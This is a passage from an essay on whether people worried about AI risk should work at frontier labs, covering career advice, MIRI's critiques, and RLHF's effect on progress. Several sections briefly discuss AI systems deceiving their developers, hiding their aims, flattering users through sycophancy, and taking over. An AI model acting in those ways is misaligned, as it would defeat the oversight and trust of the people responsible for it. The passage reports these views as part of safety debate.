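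He didn't explain why the worries were overemphasised. A reasonable defence is that one more person hardly matters in such a large field but could matter a lot in safety. This works for someone who switches to safety, but less well for someone who stays in capabilities research or whose thesis turns out to be important.

Machine learning skills transferred easily to AI safety, which Leike regarded as a set of machine learning questions that called for the same tools. He had noticed that people who tried to do independent safety research early on were usually not very successful. Newcomers at a lab could also learn from the people around them. At DeepMind, Leike sat opposite two famous professors and could take questions to experts on almost anything. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, said she owed everything she was good at to someone she had looked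 up to and could emulate.

Machine learning was also a safe career. Amodei mentioned a colleague who had just left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, and Leike said that companies wanted to pay large sums to people with the right doctorate. This security benefits the researcher more than anyone else. Career capital reduces existential risk only if the researcher eventually uses it to work on safety, and most of the well-paid alternatives were jobs making AI more useful or more capable. A few years at a lab can also change what a person wants to do next.

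### Ziegler's six weeks

Daniel Ziegler took a much shorter route than the one Leike recommended. He had studied computer science at MIT and started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, but left after two weeks. He had little background in machine learning and no research programme of his own that he thought would make a big difference. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, described his choice as one between six weeks of preparation for an OpenAI interview and a doctorate that might have taken six years.

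Ziegler asked Amodei what to learn, and Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in reinforcement learning. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them and reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms, sometimes working 12 hours a day. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs. He chose OpenAI because he found its safety team's approach the most promising, and in May 2018 he became the team's first research engineer, someone who builds and tests researchers' ideas. He said having him in that role gave Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, more time to think. The team was applying its work on human feedback to systems that used natural language.

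Comparing six weeks with six years is not quite fair. Ziegler had hoped to do useful safety research during his doctorate, and a doctorate trains people to choose problems as well as to solve them. He was already a strong programmer, was able to spend weeks studying, and was told what to study by the head of the team. Even at the end, he called his knowledge "pretty shaky". Olsson stressed that she had been lucky, because OpenAI happened to be hiring people like her when she left her own doctorate. Still, anyone who expected advanced AI soon had a good reason to copy Ziegler.

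In her guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson estimated that a software engineer would need at least 200 hours of practice, and suggested asking the team they wanted to join to check their plan. Her list of employers included OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, MIRI, a small nonprofit called Ought and a research centre at Berkeley. She said people who couldn't get a safety job could look for one that gave them relevant experience and move later.

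The guide now links to a warning that working at a leading lab "might cause harm". 80,000 Hours probably added the link later, because it first published its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in 2023. In the long interview that accompanied the guide, nobody suggested that a job at OpenAI or Google might itself be harmful.

Other advisers were just as encouraging. Ryan Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, thought that engineering on a safety team was often "a realistic and desirable goal" for a software engineer. According to *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), he gave someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI a fair chance of getting such a job at a top industry lab. 80,000 Hours' career review for safety researchers listed DeepMind and OpenAI alongside university centres in Montreal, Oxford and Berkeley. In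 a copy from November 2021, Todd (2021) wrote that 80,000 Hours had advised more than 100 people on this path and that several already worked at such places, but he didn't say how many had chosen a lab over a university.

80,000 Hours got much of this advice from people with a stake in it. Brundage had just joined OpenAI, so by November 2018 all five interviewees worked at a lab. They knew the work better than any outsider and had sincere reasons for choosing the labs. But Amodei and Leike were also hiring, and both used their interviews to ask for applications. It would have been useful to interview a critic of the labs as well.

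### Who would have taken the job?

A common defence of working at a lab is that if a careful person declines the job, someone less careful will take it. In Wiblin and Harris's interview with Ziegler, Wiblin addressed this claim by asking whom OpenAI would have hired instead of him. Ziegler thought it would have had "one fewer research engineer" for at least the next half year.

His answer can be turned into a rough formula. Suppose a recruit does *v* units of useful safety work a year and stays for *T* years. Without that person, the job stays empty for *d* years and then goes to someone who does *r* units a year. The recruit's contribution is:

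*vd* + (*v* − *r*)(*T* − *d*)

With Ziegler's half year for *d* and invented values for the rest (*v* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *T* = 3), the result is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so three years at the lab add one year's worth of work. But Ziegler also said that the team planned to keep hiring as quickly as it found good people. In that case, he was not competing for a fixed number of jobs. The later recruit would have joined anyway and worked beside him, and Ziegler would have added the full three years' worth of work.

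This shortage made joining a safety team more valuable to anyone who believed in its work, but it also meant that no less careful candidate would have taken the job instead. If the job would have stayed empty, all of the recruit's work is additional, including any that spills over into capabilities. It is therefore hard to argue both that a lab badly needs someone and that somebody worse would otherwise do the same job.

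OpenAI's second choice for a safety role would probably have cared about safety as much as its first, but been worse at the research. Amodei said he wanted only people with a deep interest in safety and that the AI community had plenty of them, but he couldn't find strong machine learning skills.

The claim fits capabilities jobs better. Olsson noted in her guide that engineering jobs outside the safety teams were likely to be more competitive, so a lab could fill them easily, often with people who gave little thought to catastrophe. But hiring a careful applicant instead makes a difference only if that person does the job differently.

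Wiblin asked both guests whether there was much value in having safety-minded people in such jobs. Ziegler thought the more people in a lab who cared about safety, the better, partly because they would help the safety team win respect, but he considered direct safety work significantly more valuable. Olsson replied that being in an organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". She could see the point of joining an unrelated project for its mentors, or of becoming an expert on how organisations make safe decisions and then getting into a position of power.

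By her own account, she went to OpenAI in 2016 partly for the prestige and pay, and partly because friends were worried about AI. She worked on software for training and testing game-playing systems, and came to take the long-term risks more seriously while she was there. Two years later she said that her technical work had not yet had much impact, but that it had taught her what she needed to know.

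## MIRI's case against the labs, 2017–2022

In 2016, MIRI's staff were on good terms with the labs. In an online question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) described most of the leading AI teams as "fairly safety-conscious". Its staff expected those teams to eagerly adopt the tools from a MIRI breakthrough in alignment if an expert could see that they worked.

A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, complained that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join". An AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. Yudkowsky answered in November 2017 with a document that MIRI kept private until May 2022, when it appeared as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

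### Six conditions for a lab worth joining

Yudkowsky graded projects as "token", "improving" or "adequate" on each dimension, with a few grades above that. A good project had to be adequate on all six:

- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control of the AGI understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. An adequate board wouldn't object if the technical staff had a way to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.
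- Research closure: the project keeps its ideas secret by default, and tells its own staff only what they need to know.
- Strong operational security: a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. Yudkowsky wanted staff to pass something like a security clearance, and the AGI to run in a guarded room with no outside connection. For the token grade, a lab had only to stop random people wandering through the building.
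- Common good commitment: leaders and staff want a good long-term future for everyone, and in the meantime they put not destroying humanity ahead of the other things they would like to do.
- Alignment mindset: somebody on the project can invent deep new safety measures and has the authority to impose them, and everybody else expects alignment to be terribly difficult.
- Resources: the project has enough talent, computing power and unpublished knowledge to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors, and preferably two.

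The emphasis on secrecy came from Yudkowsky's forecast that, for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI but be unable to use it safely, even for the limited task of stopping others from building a dangerous one. Anyone who got hold of the code during that period could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

DeepMind came closest to Yudkowsky's standard. It was the obvious candidate for an adequate lead. If it closed its research, tightened its security and somehow put the right people in charge of a sealed-off group, he thought it might be possible to save the Earth. Like Hoffman, he believed that Demis Hassabis had been building a safe lead until Musk's new lab, OpenAI, set off an arms race. OpenAI was further behind in several respects. Yudkowsky considered its safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but as far as he knew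 none of it would apply to a serious AGI. He thought OpenAI would miss even the token grade for command if Musk, who had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI, could sway the board. (Musk left the board in February 2018.) To get a serious contender out of OpenAI, Yudkowsky would have started a new organisation with whichever of its researchers could pass a screening.

He put both labs in "the basement" of a logistic success curve for alignment mindset, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success stays near zero until a project is already very good. A simple version is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the quality of the project. With invented scores, an improvement from −7 to −6 raises the chance of success from about 0.1% to 0.25%, while an equal improvement from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. So if the labs were as bad as he thought, one more good safety researcher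 would hardly change their chance of success. But a project in the basement can only reach the steep part of the curve through early improvements like these, which are worth more if other people are going to make the later ones.

An outsider could check some of these conditions, such as whether a lab publishes its code, but alignment mindset is harder to check. Yudkowsky thought that people without it often couldn't recognise it, and that a new project would get it essentially only by trusting him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. He made a partial exception for OpenAI's Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky may have been right about who understood the problem, but a standard that only two or three people can apply is of little use to a job-seeker.

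### Closed research

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) that MIRI, too, would keep most of its research results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. The policy mainly covered a programme that MIRI had started in 2017. It sought a new way to build AI systems that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks, which learn through huge numbers of small automatic adjustments.

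Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build AGI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds, so that users know how large their rounding errors can be, but it doesn't make programs faster. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might bring AGI closer if they were like probability theory, and nobody could tell in advance which they would be like.

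This uncertainty also slowed the work. Researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares added that writing papers took time and that outsiders got little from half-formed ideas, much as most physicists could ignore Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

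He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get less outside feedback, and give donors less information. It would also be less able to help or collaborate with people elsewhere working on the same problems.

Any harm the policy did to MIRI's recruiting and funding seems to have been manageable. When Soares announced the policy, MIRI had added two of the ten research staff it aimed to add in 2018 and 2019. A year later MIRI reported that it had doubled its research team in two years. Some of that growth came before the policy, though, and the new programme could use engineers, while the older work needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, more than five times its revenue in 2014.

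The loss of outside scrutiny did more damage. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Other researchers might have been able to help him find out, but they hadn't seen the work.

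MIRI was also keeping its opinion of the labs to itself. At the end of the 2018 announcement, Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as "top-of-their-class research groups" to anyone who wanted to make a difference. His recommendation doesn't strictly contradict *Six Dimensions*, because a lab can have a good safety team and still be a terrible place to build AGI. But a student who read MIRI's advice in 2018, while 80,000 Hours was sending people to the same two teams, would not have known that Yudkowsky considered both labs hopeless. When *Six Dimensions* came out, Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, explained in a comment that staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a revision they liked.

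### Working with a lab behind a wall

By September 2021 Yudkowsky saw no way for humanity to survive "through hard work alone". In an online chat with mostly anonymous guests, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicted that DeepMind would probably build AGI first. Even if DeepMind was careful, somebody else would have AGI within months or a couple of years, through theft or independent work. If the second group was Anthropic, it might hold back too, but Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies would follow, and one of them would scale its system up too far.

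He didn't think anyone could align an AGI well enough, in the time available, to stop this. If trainers taught a weak AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts and then made it much more capable, he expected the stronger version to work out that the answer is 4, because the reasoning that makes it competent at everything else goes deeper than the exception. Training a weak AI not to manipulate people might leave the same kind of shallow patch, and the first failure at a dangerous level could kill the people who would have corrected it. One guest objected that a useful system would need much deeper patches, and that its designers would see signs of trouble beforehand.

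Yudkowsky was still willing to work with people at the labs under certain conditions. He said he might be "super interested" in joining DeepMind researchers in an internal partition that kept its results secret from the rest of the company, except perhaps Hassabis. He would have considered a similar project with five particular people at Anthropic, but Anthropic seemed to him like "a package deal". He was more doubtful about OpenAI, because many of the people there who understood the danger of openness had left. In a preface, he told anyone who would rather coordinate than destroy the world not to be "too picky" and not to rule out joining Hassabis or whoever else was in the lead.

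The partitions were meant to change what researchers got rewarded for. Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers used up by producing and sharing results. A quiet internal result used a little, a public demonstration used more, and releasing the paper, the code or the finished model used the most. The steps that used more time also brought more prestige and better chances of promotion. He wanted DeepMind to let people explore interesting ideas, publish nothing and still advance, since few would give up a career to give the world more time. He thought a secret known to all 150 employees of a company would leak anyway, probably when someone talked about it over a beer.

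He also thought little of most safety research, inside the labs or outside. He thought researchers picked projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano and Chris Olah, though he expected Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late".

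### "Robustly negative"

MIRI's fullest public verdict on the labs came in December 2022. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (Bensinger, 2022) set out Soares's views, which Rob Bensinger wrote up from notes, along with some of Bensinger's own. Soares thought OpenAI's effect on the world came almost entirely from doing and sharing capabilities research, and was "robustly negative". He thought the same of DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab. In his view, all of them, and Anthropic, should stop capabilities work or at least stop publishing it.

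Soares gave three reasons. He doubted that current capabilities research would lead to a solution to alignment. Where it did help, it helped with work that many people can do in parallel, but the bottleneck was serial work, where each insight depends on the one before and adding people saves little time. He also argued that researchers already had plenty of AI systems they didn't understand, so they didn't need stronger ones before looking for a better approach.

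He also thought a lab or a single researcher could do good by stopping capabilities work even if nobody else did. If each piece of that work brings AGI a little closer, each person who declines to do it leaves a little more time. This answers the replaceability argument only if another researcher wouldn't do the same work just as soon.

Bensinger gave OpenAI credit for several things. Soares liked much of its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. He suspected that OpenAI was much better than Google Brain and Facebook at keeping research closed and secure, about as good as DeepMind, and perhaps a little worse than Anthropic. He admitted that he might hear more about OpenAI's efforts because he lived near San Francisco. OpenAI also had a much clearer alignment effort than Google or Facebook. Sam Altman talked to his critics, Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner had served on the board, and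 the company had recently published a plan for the road to AGI. But Soares was unhappy that OpenAI had shown too little interest in Christiano's research, that Dario Amodei had left, and that its safety team now focused on getting AI to solve alignment.

Bensinger and Soares thought none of this came close to making up for adding another capabilities organisation to the world. They didn't want anyone to take the compliments as encouragement to stay in the race. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, somewhat resembled the new organisation Yudkowsky had imagined in 2017, and Bensinger and Soares wanted it to stop too.

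They opposed capabilities work at the time, but not permanently. When a reader summarised their view as a general rule, Bensinger replied that Soares thought such work could be good in some contexts, just not now. Soares wanted a pause until the field had a plan that would probably work. He accepted that some trial and error with working AGI would be unavoidable, but thought people needed to know beforehand which errors would be fatal, and to have only details left to work out rather than a whole science to invent. Another reason to wait was that no project was adequate in the sense of *Six Dimensions*. Once people could be confident of a good outcome, Soares wanted AGI as soon as possible, because he thought never building it would waste nearly all of the future's value.

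Bensinger wrote much less about safety jobs, but he did say that if labs published their plans, researchers could work at the ones with better plans and avoid the rest. He hoped this would make the labs compete to be sensible. So at the end of 2022 MIRI wanted capabilities work to stop, but still saw some use in people choosing carefully between labs.

### How much depends on the forecast

Many safety researchers, most clearly Paul Christiano, shared MIRI's fears but rejected its conclusions. In an interview while he was at OpenAI, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019), he said there was no good evidence for confident pessimism, and that people who weren't worried yet might start to worry as human-level AI got closer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written after he left OpenAI, he agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately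 and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way.

That August eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions anonymously on a long list of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect disaster. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) they mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal doesn't ensure it adopts the goal. They mostly rejected his belief that safety required a "pivotal act", a single powerful step by which a small group stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Several thought people could end the danger through regulation or cooperation, perhaps with help from limited AI systems. One thought an agreement among Western labs might be enough.

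They disagreed about whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether AI would become useful for alignment before it became good at deception. If progress is smooth and useful systems come first, a safety researcher at a lab can find failures in today's model and fix them before the next one, as Jan Leike's team did with human feedback. If a new system can suddenly do much more and hide its aims, that experience may be worth little. Yudkowsky had changed his view somewhat on speed. In the 2021 chat he said that AI might spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he wasn't sure that this helped.

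According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, most people in industry safety groups lean towards Christiano, while people at MIRI lean towards Yudkowsky. Neither group was impartial, since labs hired people who thought the work could succeed and MIRI hired people who thought the usual methods would fail.

Some of MIRI's conclusions also depend more on the forecast than others. The claim that no lab was worth joining requires something like the dangerous year in *Six Dimensions*, when one leak ends the world. The case for slowing down requires only that safety research has some way to go and that people would use extra time well, and somebody who expects gradual progress can believe both.

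### MIRI's own record

In 2015 Soares named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In 2016 MIRI researchers published "Logical Induction", a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and MIRI counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it important, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found the preliminary results unimpressive, and Soares said the theory wasn't a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

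The 2017 programme was supposed to get closer to that, and it failed. MIRI was no keener on other researchers' approaches afterwards, which annoyed some of those researchers. In a comment on the 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Adam Shimi, a younger researcher whom somebody at MIRI had mentored, complained that Yudkowsky dismissed everyone else's work despite MIRI's record of choosing research with very indirect effects on alignment. Shimi later apologised for the tone. Another commenter thought they were arguing about different problems, and compared Yudkowsky to someone trying to cure ageing while people kept offering him treatments for cancer.

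MIRI's failure is only weak evidence that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believed, because MIRI had tried an unusual approach with a small team. The failure also doesn't show that the labs were doing any good, but it does matter to the choice of where to work. In Leila's case, the lab job had to be better than a useful job elsewhere, and by May 2022 Bensinger was writing that Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no research direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. He referred most engineers who wanted to work on alignment to another nonprofit.

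### From research to advocacy

When a guest in the 2021 chat asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky thought it would bring a short delay, lose a great deal of goodwill, and might end with a government building its own AGI. Two years later MIRI made public persuasion one of its main activities. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). He wrote that alignment research had not made much progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that hope of a technical solution in time had declined.

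The public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, or failing that, the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that the alternatives were even less likely to.

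One staff member added a dissent to the announcement. They thought research was still what MIRI did best, and expected influencing decision-makers at the labs to achieve more than regulation would in the next one to three years.

By 2025 MIRI's staff no longer recommended the labs' safety teams. That June Joe Rogero of MIRI wrote that when software engineers asked whether to take a job at a frontier lab, the answer was always "No." Rogero argued that these labs mainly sped up progress towards superhuman AI, and that none was on track to make it safe. Rogero credited the labs with some landmark alignment papers and much of the world's research into how neural networks work, but thought that a lab would use any safety result that could also improve a product. Learning from human feedback, for instance, had been a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. A researcher who found something important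 might also be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

Rogero had some sympathy for people who wanted to be in a position to sound the alarm. But senior staff would see the crucial information first, and some of them already said in private they planned to speak out. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may be no single moment when the evidence is clear enough to persuade outsiders. To steer a lab from within, a newcomer would have to gain influence, avoid adopting the lab's views, push the company against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Rogero believed people at OpenAI had already tried this and lost.

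The advice to join a lab for the training was also out of date. Hiring had become so competitive that anyone offered a machine learning research job was probably good enough to do useful work elsewhere, and the labs offered little mentoring. Leike and Olsson had described quite different conditions in 2018, when a lab's safety team might be a handful of people sitting near the experts.

Rogero was equally unconvinced by engineers who said that someone worse would take the job if they didn't. To do little harm, they would have to be no better at capabilities work than the next candidate, and Rogero didn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". To justify staying, they would also have to make a real difference to safety and have no better option outside the labs. Rogero thought they had better options, especially in AI policy, and MIRI was one of the employers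 on the list.

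## Whether safety-minded staff speed up AI progress, 2020–2022

In 2017 Dario Amodei thought his work might speed up AI progress a little. In 2020 he helped lead the OpenAI project that produced GPT-3, a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, which was more than a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Much of the improvement came from making the model bigger, so other developers could see that larger models were worth spending money on.

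That August, someone asked on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. The poster's friends had been raising the question since GPT-3. One person answered that OpenAI was probably shortening timelines to AGI, since it seemed to be trying to get there as fast as possible, but credited it with being careful about releases and supporting researchers like Paul Christiano. A former MIRI employee thought OpenAI's main effect was on the people it hired. It gave them money and computers, steered them towards certain problems, and surrounded them with colleagues whose opinions they might pick up. The former employee thought anyone who took safety seriously should consider working there. The original poster replied that GPT-3 might also inspire a student to go into capabilities research without much thought about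 safety.

### Four kinds of spillover

People who join a lab to make AI safer can speed up progress in at least four ways:

- Direct technical gains: they find a better way to train models, or write software that makes large models easier to work with. OpenAI's human-feedback team had to build a lot of its own infrastructure for language models, because it was working at the same time as the people developing GPT-2.
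- More useful products: they get a model to do what users want, and companies can then sell it.
- Publicity: they help produce a demonstration that persuades competitors and investors to spend more.
- Talent and revenue: they make the lab more attractive to other good researchers, and they help it earn money for the next model.

Secrecy works best against the spread of training methods, which a lab can keep to itself for a while. But a lab can't hide a popular product, and competitors may copy the idea once they know it works. Secrecy also doesn't stop a lab from spending its revenue on a larger model. A researcher who publishes only theory avoids most of these ways of speeding up progress, though the lab may still use the researcher's name to recruit people.

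### Training from human feedback

The best-documented case is the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Jan Leike and their co-authors published in 2017. It trains AI on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano told the method's history and defended his part in it.

Christiano had wanted to use the method on language models almost from the start, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members went on to do that work and became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

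In 2022 OpenAI published the results as InstructGPT. Its researchers trained GPT-3 models to imitate answers that people had written, then used reinforcement learning to make the models produce answers that people were likely to prefer. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 130 times larger. The smaller model was better at doing what users asked, even though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. For a company, this meant a more popular model that was also much cheaper to run.

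That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Christiano still thought the early work had been worth doing. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to had considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the deeper problem that a person may be unable to tell whether a very capable system's action is good. Researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in their arguments, needed the same technical components. The work also taught safety researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

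Against this, critics argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano gave several replies:

- RLHF wasn't very important commercially. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems.
- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be small too.
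- RLHF makes a model more useful without giving it much more of the abilities that would make it dangerous.
- Slowing progress by keeping AI unhelpful seemed unwise to him. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the first reply baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. In the year and a half after GPT-3, the only other capabilities lab to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because anyone could talk to it easily, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to realize this soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4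 came out.

A comparison of two of OpenAI's earlier models offered a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the models may have differed in other ways, including their training data. And since OpenAI used human ratings for both, the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added, not how a product would have done without any human feedback.

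Habryka found a second test in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that sometimes became hostile to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF determined whether a company had a product it could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do a lot to prevent terrible ones. A company worried about its reputation may care more about the terrible ones, so average quality could be a poor guide to commercial value.

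Habryka and Christiano both estimated how much closer ChatGPT had brought AGI. Habryka thought it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a 2023 total that he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

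Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his figures means RLHF sped up AI progress by four weeks or more. Christiano thought a version without reinforcement learning would have had much the same effect, so his figure for RLHF would be a small part of the one to four weeks he attributed to ChatGPT. Both figures are guesses by well-informed people, and nobody has a good way to check them.

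Another commenter objected to this defence, arguing that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made little difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner" matters here, as in most of science. He is right, but the same applies to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they got an extra year to study its weaknesses and companies got an extra year to sell it. So the fact that RLHF was coming anyway reduces both the benefit and the harm, and can't be used to dismiss only the harm.

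The extra time was less useful than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on GPT-3, so he could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited smaller models. He considered this the strongest argument that his work hadn't had much impact.

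He also thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models, with or without RLHF, and that critics were focusing on the wrong work. If he was right, Amodei's work on GPT-3 is a more important case than InstructGPT.

### When a safety test measures ability

RLHF is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work because people prefer capable assistants. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this problem is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard ability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, and calculated the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This single ability score captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's ability rank with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two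 rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Good conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
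| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several of the safety tests were about as closely related to ability as ordinary ability tests are. QuALITY is included because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains a model to do. A lab could improve its results on all of these tests by building a larger model and present this as progress on safety.

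Sycophancy is different because it got worse as models became more capable. A lab can't expect to fix it by scaling up, so a researcher who reduces it has probably improved safety in a way that ordinary progress would not have.

These correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores, not how much safety research speeds up capabilities. A test that closely tracks capability across many models can still be useful for comparing two methods on one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with what turns out to be true. Across chat models, it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But if researchers change only how one model expresses its confidence, the score may well isolate the effect of that change.

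A person with an offer from a safety team could ask how the team measures success. If its main measure rises whenever the lab trains a bigger model, the team may get credit for work that isn't especially about safety.

### Christiano on OpenAI

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Christiano gave his opinion of OpenAI's overall effect in a long LessWrong comment. He was answering someone who had asked why OpenAI's leaders would build a technology they thought might end life on Earth.

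He explained that many people at OpenAI believed hardware and research elsewhere largely determined when dangerous AI would arrive, and that they cared more about who built it and how. Compared with critics, they tended to think alignment was less likely to fail and to worry more about competition between countries. They also tended to expect little useful alignment research to happen long before AGI, which, if true, would mean that extra years of waiting achieve little.

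Christiano thought OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI. He considered this a significant downside that the company had not thought about enough. Safety-minded staff had opposed several of the decisions that sped up AI, and he linked this to many of the departures from OpenAI, though not directly to his own.

But he also thought people on LessWrong greatly overestimated the harm so far, and he suspected that acceleration was not the largest part of OpenAI's impact. He said Hoffman's complaint in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that a second lab would take away DeepMind's comfortable lead, was overstated too, since he considered that arrangement flimsy to begin with.

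Christiano then discussed two arguments he had often heard at OpenAI that accelerating AI did little harm, or even some good. One was that MIRI and the rest of the safety community had made very little progress in ten years, and most future progress would come from the attention that better AI attracted, so losing a month would matter little. Christiano thought this was wrong, largely because the safety and EA communities had been growing independently of that attention, and faster AI progress gave them less time to grow.

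The other argument was that spending more on AI early could slow later progress by reducing "hardware overhang", the computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. Suppose the largest training run so far cost $10 million and companies could afford to spend $10 billion. Once they see that bigger models work, they can increase spending a thousandfold in a few years, and AI may improve faster than anyone can adapt. If they have already reached $1 billion, they can increase spending only tenfold. A participant in the 2020 discussion had made a similar point, comparing scaled-up versions of existing models to uranium that was already lying around, and OpenAI's work to refining it in microgram quantities, which at least let people see what was coming.

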